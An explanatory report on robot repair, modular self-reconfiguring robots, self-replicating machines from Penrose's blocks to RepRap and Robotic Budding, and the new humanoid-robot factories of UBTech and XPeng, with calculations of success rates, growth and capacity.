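No follow-up published in 2025 or 2026 seems to report how often a robot succeeded or failed at diagnosing a fault in another robot and then replacing the part. *Toward Self-Repairing Ubiquitous Robots Using Goal-Oriented Agentic AI in Human-Robot Interactions* has the closest title, but in it a person does the physical work. Robot learning has improved since 2024, so a current system could probably do better than the 75 per cent with the same finger.

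### From a success rate to a working fleet

A finger that slots in is also much easier to replace than the elbow joint of a factory arm, which has cables and screws that must be tightened to set torques. Longer jobs give more chances to fail. In another ALOHA task, the arms fitted at least one gear onto a socket in 95 per cent of trials, two in 75 per cent, and all three in 40 per cent. If a joint replacement took ten steps and each succeeded 95 per cent of the time, the job would succeed about 60 per cent of the time.

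Retries can make up for a lot of this. At 75 per cent per attempt, a second try would raise the success rate to about 94 per cent and a third to 98, provided that a failed attempt does no damage and that failures are random. But a stripped screw makes the next attempt harder, and an arm that cannot handle an upside-down finger will probably fail with it every time.

Even a very high success rate on a chosen fault says little about how many breakdowns a fleet could deal with. That share is

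f₁s₁ + f₂s₂ + f₃s₃ + …

where each *f* is the fraction of breakdowns due to one kind of fault and each *s* is the success rate for repairing it. Suppose that damaged fingers cause 10 per cent of breakdowns, loose screws cause another 10 per cent, and robots can fix 75 per cent of the first and 90 per cent of the second. They could then deal with 16.5 per cent of all breakdowns. Perfecting the finger repair would add only 2.5 percentage points. Learning to fix a fault behind 30 per cent of breakdowns, even with 75 per cent success, would add 22.5.

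Laboratory trials are a good way to measure *s*, and a single success proves that a repair is physically possible. But because the researchers decide what breaks in these trials, *f* has to be measured from the service records of robots that broke down on their own.

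## Experiments on modular robots that rebuild their bodies

Most robots have many kinds of parts, and a robot mechanic would have to learn a different repair for each. Modular robots avoid much of this because they consist of repeated units, called modules, that can join in different arrangements. Replacing the whole module fixes the problem whether it has a burnt-out motor or a broken circuit board. Some modular robots can do part of this work through self-reconfiguration, which means changing their own arrangement by detaching and attaching modules.

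The Japanese engineer Toshio Fukuda introduced the idea of modular robots that rebuild their bodies in 1988. Satoshi Murata and colleagues, also in Japan, published a paper on self-repairing machines in 2001 and one on their best-known robot, M-TRAN, in 2002. M-TRAN's modules could rearrange themselves from a four-legged walker into a crawler. Magnets held the modules together in early versions, and the third version, from 2008, used mechanical hooks. Later designs include M-Blocks, which are cubes that pivot over one another, and FreeBOT, whose magnetic spheres can join at any point. Wyder and colleagues, who built the magnetic bars described in the first section, still call the field "nascent".

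### How modules join and find one another

A latch that holds firmly usually needs careful alignment. *Exploring environment exploitation for self-reconfiguration in modular robotics* (Wyder, Bae and colleagues, 2025) compares two bar-shaped modules. The larger, the Variable Topology Truss, weighs 2.8 kilograms. When it docks, one motor locks the angle of the bar's end, the robot crawls until a peg slides into a port, and a second motor closes a latch. In one test, a triangle of three bars took four and a half minutes to crawl to another triangle and latch on. The smaller module, the Truss Link from *Robot Metabolism*, has magnetic ends that snap onto any connector that comes close enough but hold less firmly.

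Modules can also share electricity through their connectors. Holdcroft's *3PAC* describes a system with three electrical contacts between modules that lets a simple modular robot run up to 62 per cent longer. The modules in *Hexagonal electrohydraulic modules for rapidly reconfigurable high-speed robots* use magnets for both the mechanical and the electrical connection. But contacts have to line up, so modules such as M-Blocks and Molecubes (cubes from an earlier self-copying experiment) can join only at certain angles. The Truss Link has no contacts, so it can join at almost any angle, but each link has to run on its own battery.

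Modules can find each other most easily while both are still attached to the robot's body. A detached module has to work out where it is, which takes three values on a floor (two for position and one for angle) and six in open space. Engineers were using infrared lights and receivers to measure all six by 2001, but reliable docking in three dimensions has remained difficult. Truss Links have no such sensors, so a person at a keyboard has to guide them by eye.

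### A path between two graphs

Engineers often plan a change of shape by drawing each arrangement as a connection graph, with a point for every module and a line for every connection. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) define the problem in *Self-Reconfiguration Planning for Deformable Quadrilateral Modular Robots* as finding a sequence of moves that turns a starting graph into a goal graph.

Suppose four modules form a chain, A–B–C–D, and the goal is a three-pointed star with B in the middle. The robot first connects D to B while D is still attached to C, then disconnects D from C. This changes the connections from AB, BC and CD to AB, BC and BD without any module coming loose. In the opposite order, D would come loose and have to get back to the robot. Because the modules are identical, a star with C in the middle would work equally well, so the planner can choose whichever is easier to reach.

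Every step also has to be physically possible. A rigid square module that pivots around a neighbour's corner needs empty space beside it to swing through, and it is attached at only one point as it turns. Gu, Gao and colleagues avoid this weak attachment with modules that fold into a rhombus and stay attached along an edge throughout. They ran their planner on a physical robot, and one of their examples takes ten pairs of connections and disconnections. *MODUR* (Gu, Lam and colleagues, 2025) presents another shape-changing module, which uses scissor-like linkages to move to an adjacent position.

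### Why more modules make it harder

The number of possible arrangements grows very quickly as modules are added. *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* counts 435 ways to join two legs and estimates about 100 billion ways to join five. A planner therefore can't check arrangements one by one, and finding the shortest sequence of moves between two arrangements is computationally hard in the standard models.

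Finding some sequence of moves is easier than finding the shortest one. In *Reconfiguration-Complete Motion Primitives with Constructive Planning for Deformable Planar Modular Robots*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved that seven or more modules on a flat grid can change between any two connected arrangements other than straight lines. Their method first turns the starting arrangement into a staircase. It then works out how the goal arrangement would turn into the same staircase and runs that plan backwards. This may take more moves than necessary. The proof applies to idealised squares, and the team has yet to test the method on hardware that corrects itself using sensors.

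Weight also limits the size of these robots, because adding modules doesn't make the connectors stronger. Pulling two Truss Link connectors apart takes about 13.7 newtons, and each link weighs 280 grams, or about 2.7 newtons, so one connection can hold up about five hanging links. A row of modules sticking out sideways puts more strain on its connectors. Doubling the row's length doubles both its weight and its average leverage, which makes the bending load at its base four times as great.

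Robots with more modules also break down more often. If a robot needs all its modules, and each has a 99 per cent chance of getting through a job, a four-module robot has a 96 per cent chance of getting through it and a hundred-module robot only 37 per cent. *Memento Mori*, a thesis from the Swiss university EPFL, describes such failures as having "the frequency of a distributed system but the severity of a centralised system."

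*Resource-sharing boosts robotic resilience*, published by EPFL engineers in 2026, reports a partial remedy. The engineers cut off the battery power, sensing and wireless communication of the central module in a robot made of four triangular modules. The neighbouring modules supplied all three, and the robot walked to a barrier and squeezed underneath. Sharing only one or two of these resources would not have stopped reliability from falling as the number of modules grew. The test left the central module's motors intact, though, and modules can't share motors.

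A module deep inside the body is hard to replace directly because no spare can reach it. *Stress-Sharing for Decentralized Fault Repair in Modular Spacecraft* (2026) outlines two established approaches, moving the gap through the structure and rebuilding the body around it. In the first, modules move into the gap one after another until it reaches the surface, where a spare can fill it. Each step requires working latches and a few more planned moves.

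### Robot metabolism

*Robot Metabolism*, published in *Science Advances* in July 2025, describes robots that grew from single modules and replaced one of their own modules. Wyder and colleagues set two criteria. The robot must grow on its own, with no physical help except from robots made of the same components. The only things it may take in from outside are energy and material in the form of robots or robot parts. The second criterion is lenient, because a finished module with motors and a battery counts as material.

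A contracted Truss Link is 28 centimetres long, and its two motors can extend it to 43. The magnet at each end is a ball that turns freely in its holder, so it can attract other magnets from a wide range of directions. When a motor contracts fully, it draws the magnet back inside its shell and breaks the connection.

In the main experiment, six separate links formed a triangle and a three-pointed star. The two joined into a flat diamond with a tail, which crawled off a ledge and folded into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick. The speeds below are based on the team's measurements on a 10-degree downward slope.

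| Arrangement | Links | What it can do | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single link | 1 | Crawl forwards and backwards | 9.7 cm a minute |
| Triangle | 3 | Steer around obstacles | 2.3 cm a minute |
| Diamond with a tail | 6 | Cross a 25 mm ledge and fold itself up | Not reported |
| Tetrahedron | 6 | Topple onto obstacles | 10.9 cm a minute |
| Tetrahedron with a stick | 7 | Move faster | 18.2 cm a minute |

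Wyder and colleagues report that the stick made the tetrahedron over 66.5 per cent faster, which is consistent with their figures. Without the stick, the robot covered 0.2674 body lengths in each 36-second cycle, or 0.00743 a second. With it, the robot covered only 0.1979 body lengths per cycle, but each cycle took 16 seconds, so it moved at 0.01237 body lengths a second, 1.665 times as fast. Results with the stick varied widely, with a standard deviation about three quarters of the average, and the team left out footage in which a robot got stuck. Growth also did not always increase speed, as a triangle was much slower than a single link.

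The ledge was there for a good reason. Bars lying flat on the floor can push only sideways, so they cannot lift their own centre. Wyder, Bae and colleagues give the total force the bars need as

F = mg / sin α

where *mg* is the weight they have to lift and *α* is the angle at which they already slope upwards. At 1 degree they must push with 57 times that weight, but at 10 degrees with less than 6 times. A ledge or a mound provides the first few degrees. In the same paper, seven of the larger truss bars crawled over a ramp and a box until their centre was high enough, and then stood up as a tetrahedron. The ground did part of the work in both cases, and the researchers had built it for the purpose.

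People controlled the Truss Links in every physical trial. They took 43 attempts to fold the first tetrahedron, including those made while the team was still adjusting the ledge and the operator was still learning. They succeeded on the sixth attempt after the last adjustment.

To see how often the same shapes would form by chance, the team simulated 2,000 runs of 20 minutes each, with random starting positions and random motor commands. The diamond with a tail appeared in 44.3 per cent of them, partly because the team chose a starting area to match the physical trial. The tetrahedron never appeared. Wyder and colleagues argue that it would have appeared with enough runs, so Truss Links could grow even if they moved at random. They may be right, but with no successes in 2,000 runs, the chance per run is probably less than about 0.15 per cent and could be far lower. A trained controller might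 do much better than random movement.

A finished tetrahedron can make the next one easier to form. In another experiment, a tetrahedron stood on a platform, reached down through a slot with its stick and lifted the centre of a flat arrangement below, whose loose links then shuffled into place. The lifting robot had to brace its stick against the edge of the slot, because a whole tetrahedron is too heavy for one magnetic connection. The team tried various set-ups over 61 trials. After the final change, the method worked in 3 of 10 attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate from about 11 to 60 per cent. Operator mistakes, low batteries and poor WiFi were common causes of failure.

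### The "dead" link

Two kinds of damage test came closer to repair. In the first, the team let robots crawl off a 30-centimetre ledge. The landing broke the connections between their links but did not damage the links themselves, and the operator tried to put the robots back together. A triangle, a star and a diamond with a tail each recovered at least once. In one case the diamond split into a triangle and a star, and the star had to crawl off the triangle before it could reconnect. Several other attempts failed, some because links rolled away down the ramp.

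In the second test, the robot replaced one of its links. Each Truss Link is programmed to contract fully and let go when its battery runs too low. The tetrahedron with a stick first attached itself to a spare link. The old stick then ran its shutdown sequence, fell off and rolled down the slope. The tetrahedron toppled over twice to get into position, picked up the spare and walked on with it. The replacement took less than six minutes from the moment the old stick began to let go.

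The old link therefore helped with its own removal, but a link that failed abruptly might not. This is an inference from the design, as the team did not test such a failure. A spring holds each magnet at the tip of its connector unless the link contracts fully, so if a motor jammed or a controller burned out while the link was extended, its magnets would stay attached. The neighbouring links might free themselves by withdrawing their own magnets, but three of them meet at the top of the tetrahedron, and the top could come apart if all three detached at once. Other links might be able to pull the failed one away, which would be worth testing.

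The robot would also have to notice the failure. Truss Links monitor their battery voltage but have no motion or current sensors. The bricks in *Smart Cellular Bricks for Decentralized Shape Classification and Damage Recovery* can sense their shape but lack motors. Their designers leave motors and the ability to recruit replacement bricks from a pool to future work. Lipson's group has built a module with two joints and magnetic docking, but an operator steered it in the trials reported in *Robotic Budding* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

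### Northwestern's legged metamachines

Truss Links crawl a few centimetres a minute, but the modular robots that engineers at Northwestern University described in March 2026 can run, jump and turn themselves upright. Each module is a half-metre leg made of two rods joined by a ball, which holds a motor, a battery and a circuit board. The engineers call a robot made of several legs a metamachine.

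In Northwestern University's *Evolved robots are born to run and refuse to die* (2026), software chose most of the body shapes. The team generated half a million random designs, trained a neural network to describe each with eight numbers, and searched those numbers for bodies that learned to walk well in simulation. People then assembled the best three-, four- and five-legged designs. The paper reports that these robots crossed gravel, mud, sand and tree roots without retraining.

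For the damage tests, the team used a four-legged robot made of five modules, one of which served as its spine. They trained separate controllers in simulation for different missing limbs, then trained a single network to imitate them all. In simulated tests with new, randomly placed cuts, this network usually moved the robot better than the robot's original walking controller. It also worked reasonably well when one or two motors went limp but stayed attached, a fault not included in its training. This fault is much closer to an abrupt breakdown than the Truss Link test, although the robot dragged the dead module along instead of replacing it. The team also filmed physical robots that withstood damage to their bodies.

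Software controlled the physical robots' joints using only sensors inside the modules, although a person could order a jump. The software ran on a separate computer, which sent each motor a new target 20 times a second over WiFi. Interrupting that signal would have disconnected the legs from the software. The engineers used the outside computer for convenience. Each module has enough processing power to control itself, so a later version may not have this weakness.

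The modules cannot rejoin unless a person bolts them together. According to the university's announcement, a missing leg can "roll home and rejoin its team". A separated leg can roll by itself, but *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* describes docks that fasten with machine screws, and a leg has no tool for driving a screw. Its one motor turns its two rods relative to each other. The engineers chose these rigid docks because a running, jumping robot puts large forces on its connections from every direction. A latch that could withstand those forces and also open and close by itself would be a considerable advance.

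### Swapping a module and making one

Cannibalisation works better with interchangeable modules than with the factory arms in the first section. If most failures in a fleet of arms are in the elbow joints, the fleet runs short of those while good wrist joints go unused. Identical modules can go anywhere in the body, so any working one is a potential spare. A modular fleet without new parts would still shrink as modules failed, because exchanging modules doesn't add working ones.

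People have to make each module before a robot can add it. For a Truss Link, they print the plastic shells, buy the motors, batteries, magnets and microcontroller, and assemble everything with screws and hot glue. The materials cost more than $200 per link, or over $1,400 for a tetrahedron with a stick. Northwestern's engineers also printed the rods and balls of their robotic legs, but used chips from several outside manufacturers. Both kinds of robot depend on a supply of ready-made parts, somewhat like the one von Neumann imagined, except that each part is already a small robot.

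Better modules might increase this dependence. Wyder and colleagues suggest custom motors and circuit boards, and hope to eventually build single robots from millions of microscopic modules. Such robots might be able to replace damaged parts almost anywhere in their bodies, but their modules would probably be much harder to make outside a specialised factory than a plastic bar with two shop-bought motors.

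## Experiments on robots that build copies of themselves

A robot that can pick up ready-made modules may also be able to assemble them into a second robot. Engineers have built robots that do this since the early 2000s, and the first self-copying blocks date from 1957.

Von Neumann's warning about parts that do too much applies to all these experiments. It also matters who put the parts in place and whether the copy could make another copy. NASA's lunar team recommended checking whether it could, which Freitas and Merkle call the "fertility test". This test alone is too easy to pass. A row of dominoes would pass it because each falling domino makes another fall, even though somebody had to stand them all on end first.

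Hod Lipson, whose group built two of the machines described below, told The Engineer that self-replication is "a continuum", rather than something a machine either can or can't do. That seems right, since even animals need food that other organisms have made.

### Blocks that copy when shaken

The British geneticist Lionel Penrose and his son Roger, a physicist, cut blocks of two shapes, A and B, from plywood or hard rubber. They put the blocks on a track where they could slide but not pass one another, and shook it. Loose blocks bumped together without joining. But when the Penroses added a linked AB pair, its tilted blocks tilted the loose ones they hit, and those hooked together as new AB pairs. A BA pair likewise produced more BA pairs.

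The same blocks had to be able to form either pair because the Penroses wanted to exclude chain reactions such as fire, which also spreads by making more of itself. They required that the units could form more than one design, and that the "seed" already present determined which one appeared.

Lionel Penrose later designed a version that worked on a flat surface. Its seed was two linked columns of blocks with hooks and levers. The first loose column to join the seed released one of the two hooks holding the seed together. The second released the other hook, and the group of four columns split into two pairs. A blocking device kept more columns from joining before the split. Freitas and Merkle report that Edward Moore built the simpler track version in 1962 and found that it worked reasonably well.

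Saul Griffith, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), extended the idea to strings of tiles in any order. His tiles were pink or blue, and shaped to join only tiles of the same colour. The first tile in a string catches a matching loose tile. That connection opens the next tile, which catches its own match, and so on along the string. Earlier connections between the two strings release as new ones form, so only one connection at a time holds the copy to the original. When the last tile arrives, the strings separate and both are ready to copy again.

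Each tile reacts only to its neighbours, so no computer directs this process. Freitas and Merkle describe a 2003 prototype, made of Lego and laser-cut plastic, that copied a string of two tiles using only five internal states. *Machines making other machines* (2005) describes the MIT group's next step, a system meant to copy correctly even though its components arrive at random.

Griffith wanted simple tiles to keep costs down. A microcontroller costs very little, but an object made of a million parts would cost $10,000 even if each part cost only one cent. His tiles and Penrose's blocks come closest to copying from simple parts without an operator, but the products are only pairs or strings of blocks that can't carry, repair or manufacture anything.

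### Robots that assemble robots

In 2003 a group at Johns Hopkins University built what its members believed was the first fully autonomous self-replicating robot. Jackrit Suthakorn designed it under Gregory Chirikjian, and Andrew Cushing, a local high-school student, helped build it. The robot had four subassemblies: a controller, a left track, a right track, and a gripper with sensors.

People laid out the parts for a copy at known places on a two-by-three-metre floor, with the new controller already at the assembly spot. The robot followed painted lines to each of the other three parts, gripped it, carried it to the controller and pushed it into place. Magnets and shaped blocks corrected small errors in alignment. The whole job took 135 seconds. Twenty seconds later the copy switched itself on, followed a line to the starting point and began building the next robot.

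The group ran more than 20 trials, with slight gripping errors in a few when parts were out of place. The copies also passed the fertility test. This is still one of the best results in the field, because nobody steered the robot and its copies had all its abilities. But the robot made only three connections per copy, and its controller came already assembled. Suthakorn and Chirikjian argued that self-replicating robots for space would not be realistic until machines could copy their control circuits too. Their students built simple demonstrations of this kind of circuit copying.

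Using simpler parts leaves more of the work to the robot. *Robotic self-replication* (Lee and Chirikjian, 2007) describes a robot that assembled a working copy of itself from six simpler subassemblies in a partly structured environment. An earlier machine by Matthew Moses used 16 kinds of snap-together parts. According to *RepRap* (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011), it could in principle build a copy of itself, but its frame was not stiff enough and it needed outside help to finish.

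Lipson's group, then at Cornell University, instead put more into each part. *Self-reproducing machines* (Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams, 2005) presented robots made of cubes now known as Molecubes. Each cube is about the size of a fist and, as Weiss reports, contains a microprocessor, a motor and electromagnets. A diagonal cut divides the cube into two halves that swivel against each other, so a tower of cubes can bend like an arm, pick up a loose cube and put it down somewhere else.

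A tower of four cubes built a second tower in two and a half minutes. Each cube followed a schedule of movements triggered by time and by contact with other cubes, according to Assembly Magazine. People supplied new cubes at two feeding points, and the table supplied the electricity. In KMUW's *Birds do it, bees do it, now robots do too* (2005), Lipson stresses how much the robots depended on getting cubes in a particular place at a particular time. Viktor Zykov, who led the work, called self-reproduction "the ultimate form of self-repair". A robot that can build a whole replacement doesn't need to diagnose a fault, but it uses a full set of parts when only one may have failed.

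### Stronger joints and scattered parts

MIT's Center for Bits and Atoms wants to make robots that can build large structures and, when needed, more robots. Its robots are made of voxels, hollow building blocks that carry weight, electricity and data. The robots move like inchworms over the structure they are building. In 2022 the group published software that determines when to build more robots and how big to make them. Reports of "self-replicating swarms" referred to this system, but its physical robots could not yet copy themselves. Neil Gershenfeld, the centre's director, says in MIT News' *Flocks of assembler robots show potential for making larger structures* that the group was "almost — but not quite" at the point where one robot makes another that walks away.

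The magnetic joints were too weak, so Smith, Abdel-Rahman and Gershenfeld (2024), in *Self-Reconfigurable Robots for Collaborative Discrete Lattice Assembly*, replaced them with solder that melts at a low temperature. Small resistors heat each joint, which takes about six minutes to melt and set again. With these joints, one robot stacked eight motorised modules into a second robot. At six minutes each, the seven joints between the modules would take at least 42 minutes to solder.

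A person handed the robot each module, and a central computer planned the movements. When the first robot could no longer reach the top of the second, the unfinished robot bent down to receive its last modules. The two then built a small beam together, although the group reports no third robot. In a separate walking test, the failure rate was 7.1 per cent, mainly because the robot couldn't detect when a step had gone wrong.

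In October 2026 Lipson's group published *Robotic Budding*, in which the parts no longer have to be placed at fixed points. Each module has two triangular segments joined by a pair of motorised hinges, and contains a battery and a microcontroller. Each end has five magnets and can attach to any other end. Three modules make a "trilobite" and five make a "seal" with rear flippers.

To copy the seal, the researchers scattered five spare modules around it. An operator watched the robot and steered it with three commands, forward, left and right, until it had attached all five. Doubling the distance between magnets cuts their pull to a sixteenth, so the operator had to steer the robot very close to each module. The new modules lay flat, then folded into the shape of a seal while still attached to the parent. The operator then started a programmed sequence in which the two bodies moved against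 each other until the magnets between them separated.

Zhang and colleagues use a number, σ, to show that the parent kept its own modules. For two robots of *n* modules each,

σ = (original modules still in the parent + new modules in the offspring) / 2n

The seal scored (5 + 5)/10 = 1, and would have scored 0.8 if parent and offspring had exchanged one module. The measure distinguishes budding, in which a parent grows an offspring from new material, from a robot splitting in half. It doesn't account for how hard the modules were to make.

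The group made one seal and one trilobite in this way. Both offspring matched their parents, and the seal's offspring turned on command, but the group has not yet tested whether either offspring can make a copy. The operator judged by eye whether each module had attached. Zhang and colleagues call the results preliminary and are working on sensor-based control, more trials and a second generation.

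The seal worked in much less orderly surroundings than the Johns Hopkins robot of 2003, but it needed an operator who could see where the modules lay. The earlier robot ran autonomously because people had painted its route on the floor. Better software could probably replace the seal's operator, perhaps soon.

### A printer that makes some of its own parts

RepRap, a 3D printer that Adrian Bowyer invented at the University of Bath, reverses this division of labour. The machine makes parts and people assemble them. Bowyer reasoned that machines make objects accurately and tirelessly but, in his team's words, "fumble at manipulative tasks that would not tax a small child". He compared the printer to a flower and its owners to bees, because people help it to reproduce and it prints useful things for them in return.

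The printer melts a plastic filament and lays it down in layers. Bowyer's team ruled out printing methods that use lasers, because a printer probably couldn't make one. Any other part it couldn't make had to be cheap and widely available. People finished assembling the first copy in 2008. The parent machine had printed all its plastic parts except a belt tensioner, which the new machine printed for itself in about 20 minutes.

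How much of itself the printer makes depends on the counting.

| Way of counting | Share that the printer makes |
|---|---|
| Number of parts, leaving out nuts, bolts and washers | 48 per cent |
| Number of parts, including them | 13 per cent |
| Weight (second version) | At most about a fifth |

Jones and colleagues give the first two figures. The third is a rough estimate from their data, in which the second version weighs 7 kilograms and contains 1.11 litres of printed plastic. That plastic would weigh less than 1.4 kilograms even if every part were solid. Printing a full set of parts takes roughly 60 to 75 hours at the printer's normal speed.

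In *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine*, Sells (2009) estimated that design changes could raise the share of its own parts that the printer can make from 48 per cent to 67 per cent. Three new print heads, for resin, a conductive alloy and flexible plastic, might raise it to 94 per cent. The RepRap project later gave a figure of 70 per cent on its website and planned for printers to make their own circuits, though not the chips. Sells expected that printers would not be able to make their motors, cables, heating element and some of their electronics until the far future. A printer at 94 per cent would therefore still need parts made elsewhere to move and to heat its plastic.

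RepRap shows that a machine can make many of its own spare parts. The second version typically ran for several hundred hours before failing, and Bowyer's team did not worry much about repairs because owners could easily print new parts. Copies did not get worse from one generation to the next, because the design includes screws for adjusting each new machine. People made those adjustments with callipers, which the printer can't make.

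### Why living robots are a poor guide

Xenobots are tiny clumps of living frog cells that move around a dish. In 2021 Sam Kriegman and colleagues reported that xenobots could make more of themselves. Brown announced them as the first self-replicating living robots in *AI-designed Xenobots reveal entirely new form of biological self-replication*. A parent of about 3,000 cells pushes hundreds of loose stem cells into a pile, which becomes a new xenobot within a few days. The line normally died out quickly, but a C-shaped parent designed by computer kept it going for more generations.

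By the test used for the other machines, the researchers supplied very complex parts. Each loose cell already contained a complete set of genetic instructions and the means to make proteins, release energy and stick to its neighbours. *There’s Plenty of Room Right Here* notes that frog skin cells with a standard frog genome can form a xenobot by themselves. *Mind the matter* likewise describes the copying as happening when xenobots meet "naive" stem cells. The parent only pushes the cells together. Motors and chips pushed together in the same way would not assemble themselves into a robot.

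Kriegman draws much the same contrast in his part of Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues' *Biological Robots*. He writes that it is exceedingly difficult to make a soft robot from artificial materials do more than wiggle in place. Making a xenobot took careful planning, but it was essentially a matter of putting the right living material into the right shape, since evolution had already done the hardest part.

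Bacteria are a stronger example of self-copying than xenobots, because some of them live on little more than minerals and build everything else themselves. But cells copy themselves using molecules that assemble in water, and there is no obvious way to make a steel bearing, a copper winding or a silicon chip by that method. A machine made of cells might one day be useful, but it would need different supplies and controls from a robot made of metal and silicon.

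Biology also suggests that full closure isn't the only thing that matters. Jones and colleagues point out that almost every species depends on others, the exceptions being a few microbes that can live alone among minerals. Dependence hasn't stopped most organisms from spreading, because nobody can cut off their supplies. Robots with low closure could likewise multiply wherever parts were plentiful and nobody controlled access to them.

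### What the builders supplied

| System | Parts supplied | How the parts came together | Could a copy make another? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penrose blocks, 1957 | Shaped blocks without motors | Shaking | Yes |
| Johns Hopkins robots, 2003 and 2007 | Four complex or six simpler subassemblies | People laid them out and the robot joined them | Yes, in 2003 |
| Griffith's strings, 2003–2005 | Tiles with hooks and simple logic | Loose tiles arrived at random and latched on | The design allows it |
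| Molecubes, 2005 | Cubes with a motor, magnets and a processor | People fed them in and the robot stacked them | Possible in principle, as every cube held the plan |
| RepRap, 2008 | Motors, electronics, metal parts and plastic filament | People assembled the machine | Yes, with people's help |
| Xenobots, 2021 | Living frog cells | Xenobots pushed loose cells into piles | For a few generations |
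| MIT voxel robots, 2024 | Eight modules with motors or grippers and circuit boards | A person fed them in and the robot stacked them | The copy worked but built no third robot |
| Robotic Budding, 2026 | Modules with motors, a battery and a computer | A person steered the robot to them | Not yet tested |

Whenever one of these robots assembled another working robot, people supplied the motors and electronics ready-made. A new seal, for instance, contains ten motors, five batteries and five microcontrollers, and its parent made none of them. RepRap makes some of its own parts from raw plastic, but it can't assemble them, and people also have to supply its motors and chips.

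These experiments are few, and their use of ready-made parts partly reflects the researchers' goals. A laboratory that studies assembly has little reason to build its own motors. RepRap is better evidence that motors and chips are hard for a self-copying machine to make, because its designers tried to raise the share of parts it could make and still had to leave those out.

Researchers could combine the two approaches by having robot arms assemble a printer from printed parts. The experiment would be worthwhile, and current robots might manage much of the assembly, although nuts, bolts and washers make up 73 per cent of a RepRap's parts and are awkward to handle. Success would remove the need for people in assembly, but motors and chips would still have to be bought.

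### How fast the copies could multiply

The copying times in these experiments look alarming if the supply of parts is unlimited. If every Johns Hopkins robot had its own floor and parts and started on a new copy immediately, the number of robots would double every 135 seconds, not counting the short pause before a copy switches on. One robot would become 1,024 in under 23 minutes.

Those robots would also have used 4,092 ready-made subassemblies. If suppliers could deliver only one set of four an hour, the population would grow by 24 robots a day instead of doubling repeatedly. Faster robots would not increase that rate unless the supply of parts also grew.

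RepRap is a real case of rapid growth. Jones and colleagues estimate that the four machines in existence at the start of 2008 had led to about 4,500 derived machines two and a half years later. That is about ten doublings, or one every three months. People did all the assembly, and the total includes an unknown number of related printers that could make RepRap parts but few or none of their own.

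The RepRap team could estimate how many of its printers existed partly because the printers needed parts they could not print. Sales of electronics kits showed that at least 3,000 machines existed, even though anybody could download the design and build one without telling the project. Overseers might also be able to track self-copying robots by counting purchases of motors or chips. This method misses machines with parts from other sources, and some RepRap owners did build their own electronics.

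## Repair and production in robot factories and in the field

Two Chinese companies started production lines for humanoid robots in September 2026. One of them, UBTech, describes its plant as "robots building robots". If that were literally true, it would be physical self-replication on an industrial scale. Both companies also have to keep their robots working after delivery. Daily use can show which parts fail and how often, which laboratory trials cannot, if the makers publish the results.

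### Who builds the robots in Liuzhou

UBTech's plant in Liuzhou, southern China, can make a robot every ten minutes and has a planned capacity of more than 10,000 a year, according to *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes as "Robots Making Robots" Takes Shape* (2026), an article from the car-industry news service Gasgoo. Two of UBTech's own humanoid models work there with human operators, unstacking, loading and carrying goods.

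Other equipment does most of the machine work in final assembly. *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory* (Kanchwala, 2026) lists robotic arms, driverless vehicles, rotating worktables and power-assist manipulators. A power-assist manipulator is usually a hoist that takes the weight of a heavy part while a person guides it into place, so people probably do much of the fitting. Each finished robot then goes through more than four hours of tests. UBTech does not seem to have published how many people work at the plant or which steps they do by hand.

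The humanoids therefore mostly move materials for a line on which robot arms and people assemble more humanoids. People with forklifts could take over the humanoids' work, but the line would probably stop if the people left.

UBTech has not published a list of the parts that arrive finished, but the steps it describes start with unloading components, and none involves making a motor, a battery or a chip. Pang Jianxin, a UBTech vice-president, says in People's Daily's *Des robots qui construisent des robots* (2026) that mass-producing complex components would be extremely difficult without China's supply chain, unless the company gave up its cost advantage entirely.

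### XPeng's line

The electric-car maker XPeng started its line four days before UBTech. Its IRON humanoid went through automated final assembly and walked off the line by itself, according to Xinhua's *XPeng starts humanoid robot production line, targets mass production by year-end* (2026). XPeng says it has automated more than 80 per cent of the line's core processes, in an industry that has mostly relied on small batches and manual work.

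That percentage is hard to interpret because XPeng has not said which processes it counts as core. If there were 50 core processes, people could still be doing ten, probably the most difficult ones. Gasgoo's *XPENG IRON Production Set for January 2027, Official Debut Slated for Q2* (2026) reports that in November the company's chairman, He Xiaopeng, went further and described the assembly line as fully automated. No outside body seems to have checked either claim.

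The first IRONs will work in XPeng's shops and industrial parks, where they will greet customers, guide visitors, carry out inspections and handle small items. They may therefore be less involved in building robots than UBTech's are, even if XPeng's production line needs fewer people. The number of people a factory needs matters more for control than whether its machines resemble the robots it makes, because a factory that could assemble robots without human labour would remove one of the overseers' means of control.

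### Capacity and output

At one robot every ten minutes, UBTech could make 10,000 in about 1,670 hours, or 208 eight-hour shifts. UBTech sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, before the plant opened. (Its total of 16,123 humanoids includes smaller models.) The new line could build 921 in less than four weeks of single shifts, so orders are likely to limit production long before the line's speed does.

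UBTech had aimed to produce 10,000 humanoids in 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer* (2026). Its deliveries for 2025 are uncertain, as The Irish Times reports 500 factory humanoids and VnExpress' *Humanoid robots only half as efficient as humans* reports 1,000.

XPeng's line is rated to make one robot every two and a half minutes at full capacity, Faisal (2026) reports in *XPeng's IRON Humanoid Is Heading to the Factory Floor*. So far the company has validated one production unit. In September it promised mass production by the end of 2026, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG Robot Production Line Officially Activated* (2026), and it has since moved the date to January 2027. Another Chinese company, Matrix, had made only a few hundred robots when it said it could deliver 5,000 within the year, according to the business magazine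 Fortune (2026).

If better software suddenly made humanoids much more useful, factories with idle capacity could increase production faster than past sales suggest, up to the limit of their parts supply.

### Keeping a robot charged

UBTech's Walker S2 can change its own battery, at least in demonstrations. A robot that does this needs a second battery or some other supply to stay powered while the flat battery is out. The robot is fitting a ready-made part to itself, but the job is easy because the battery is always in the same place and is designed to come out. According to TechSpot's *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans*, a person still has to swap the Walker S2's hands for different tasks, and continuous factory work will require more durable joints.

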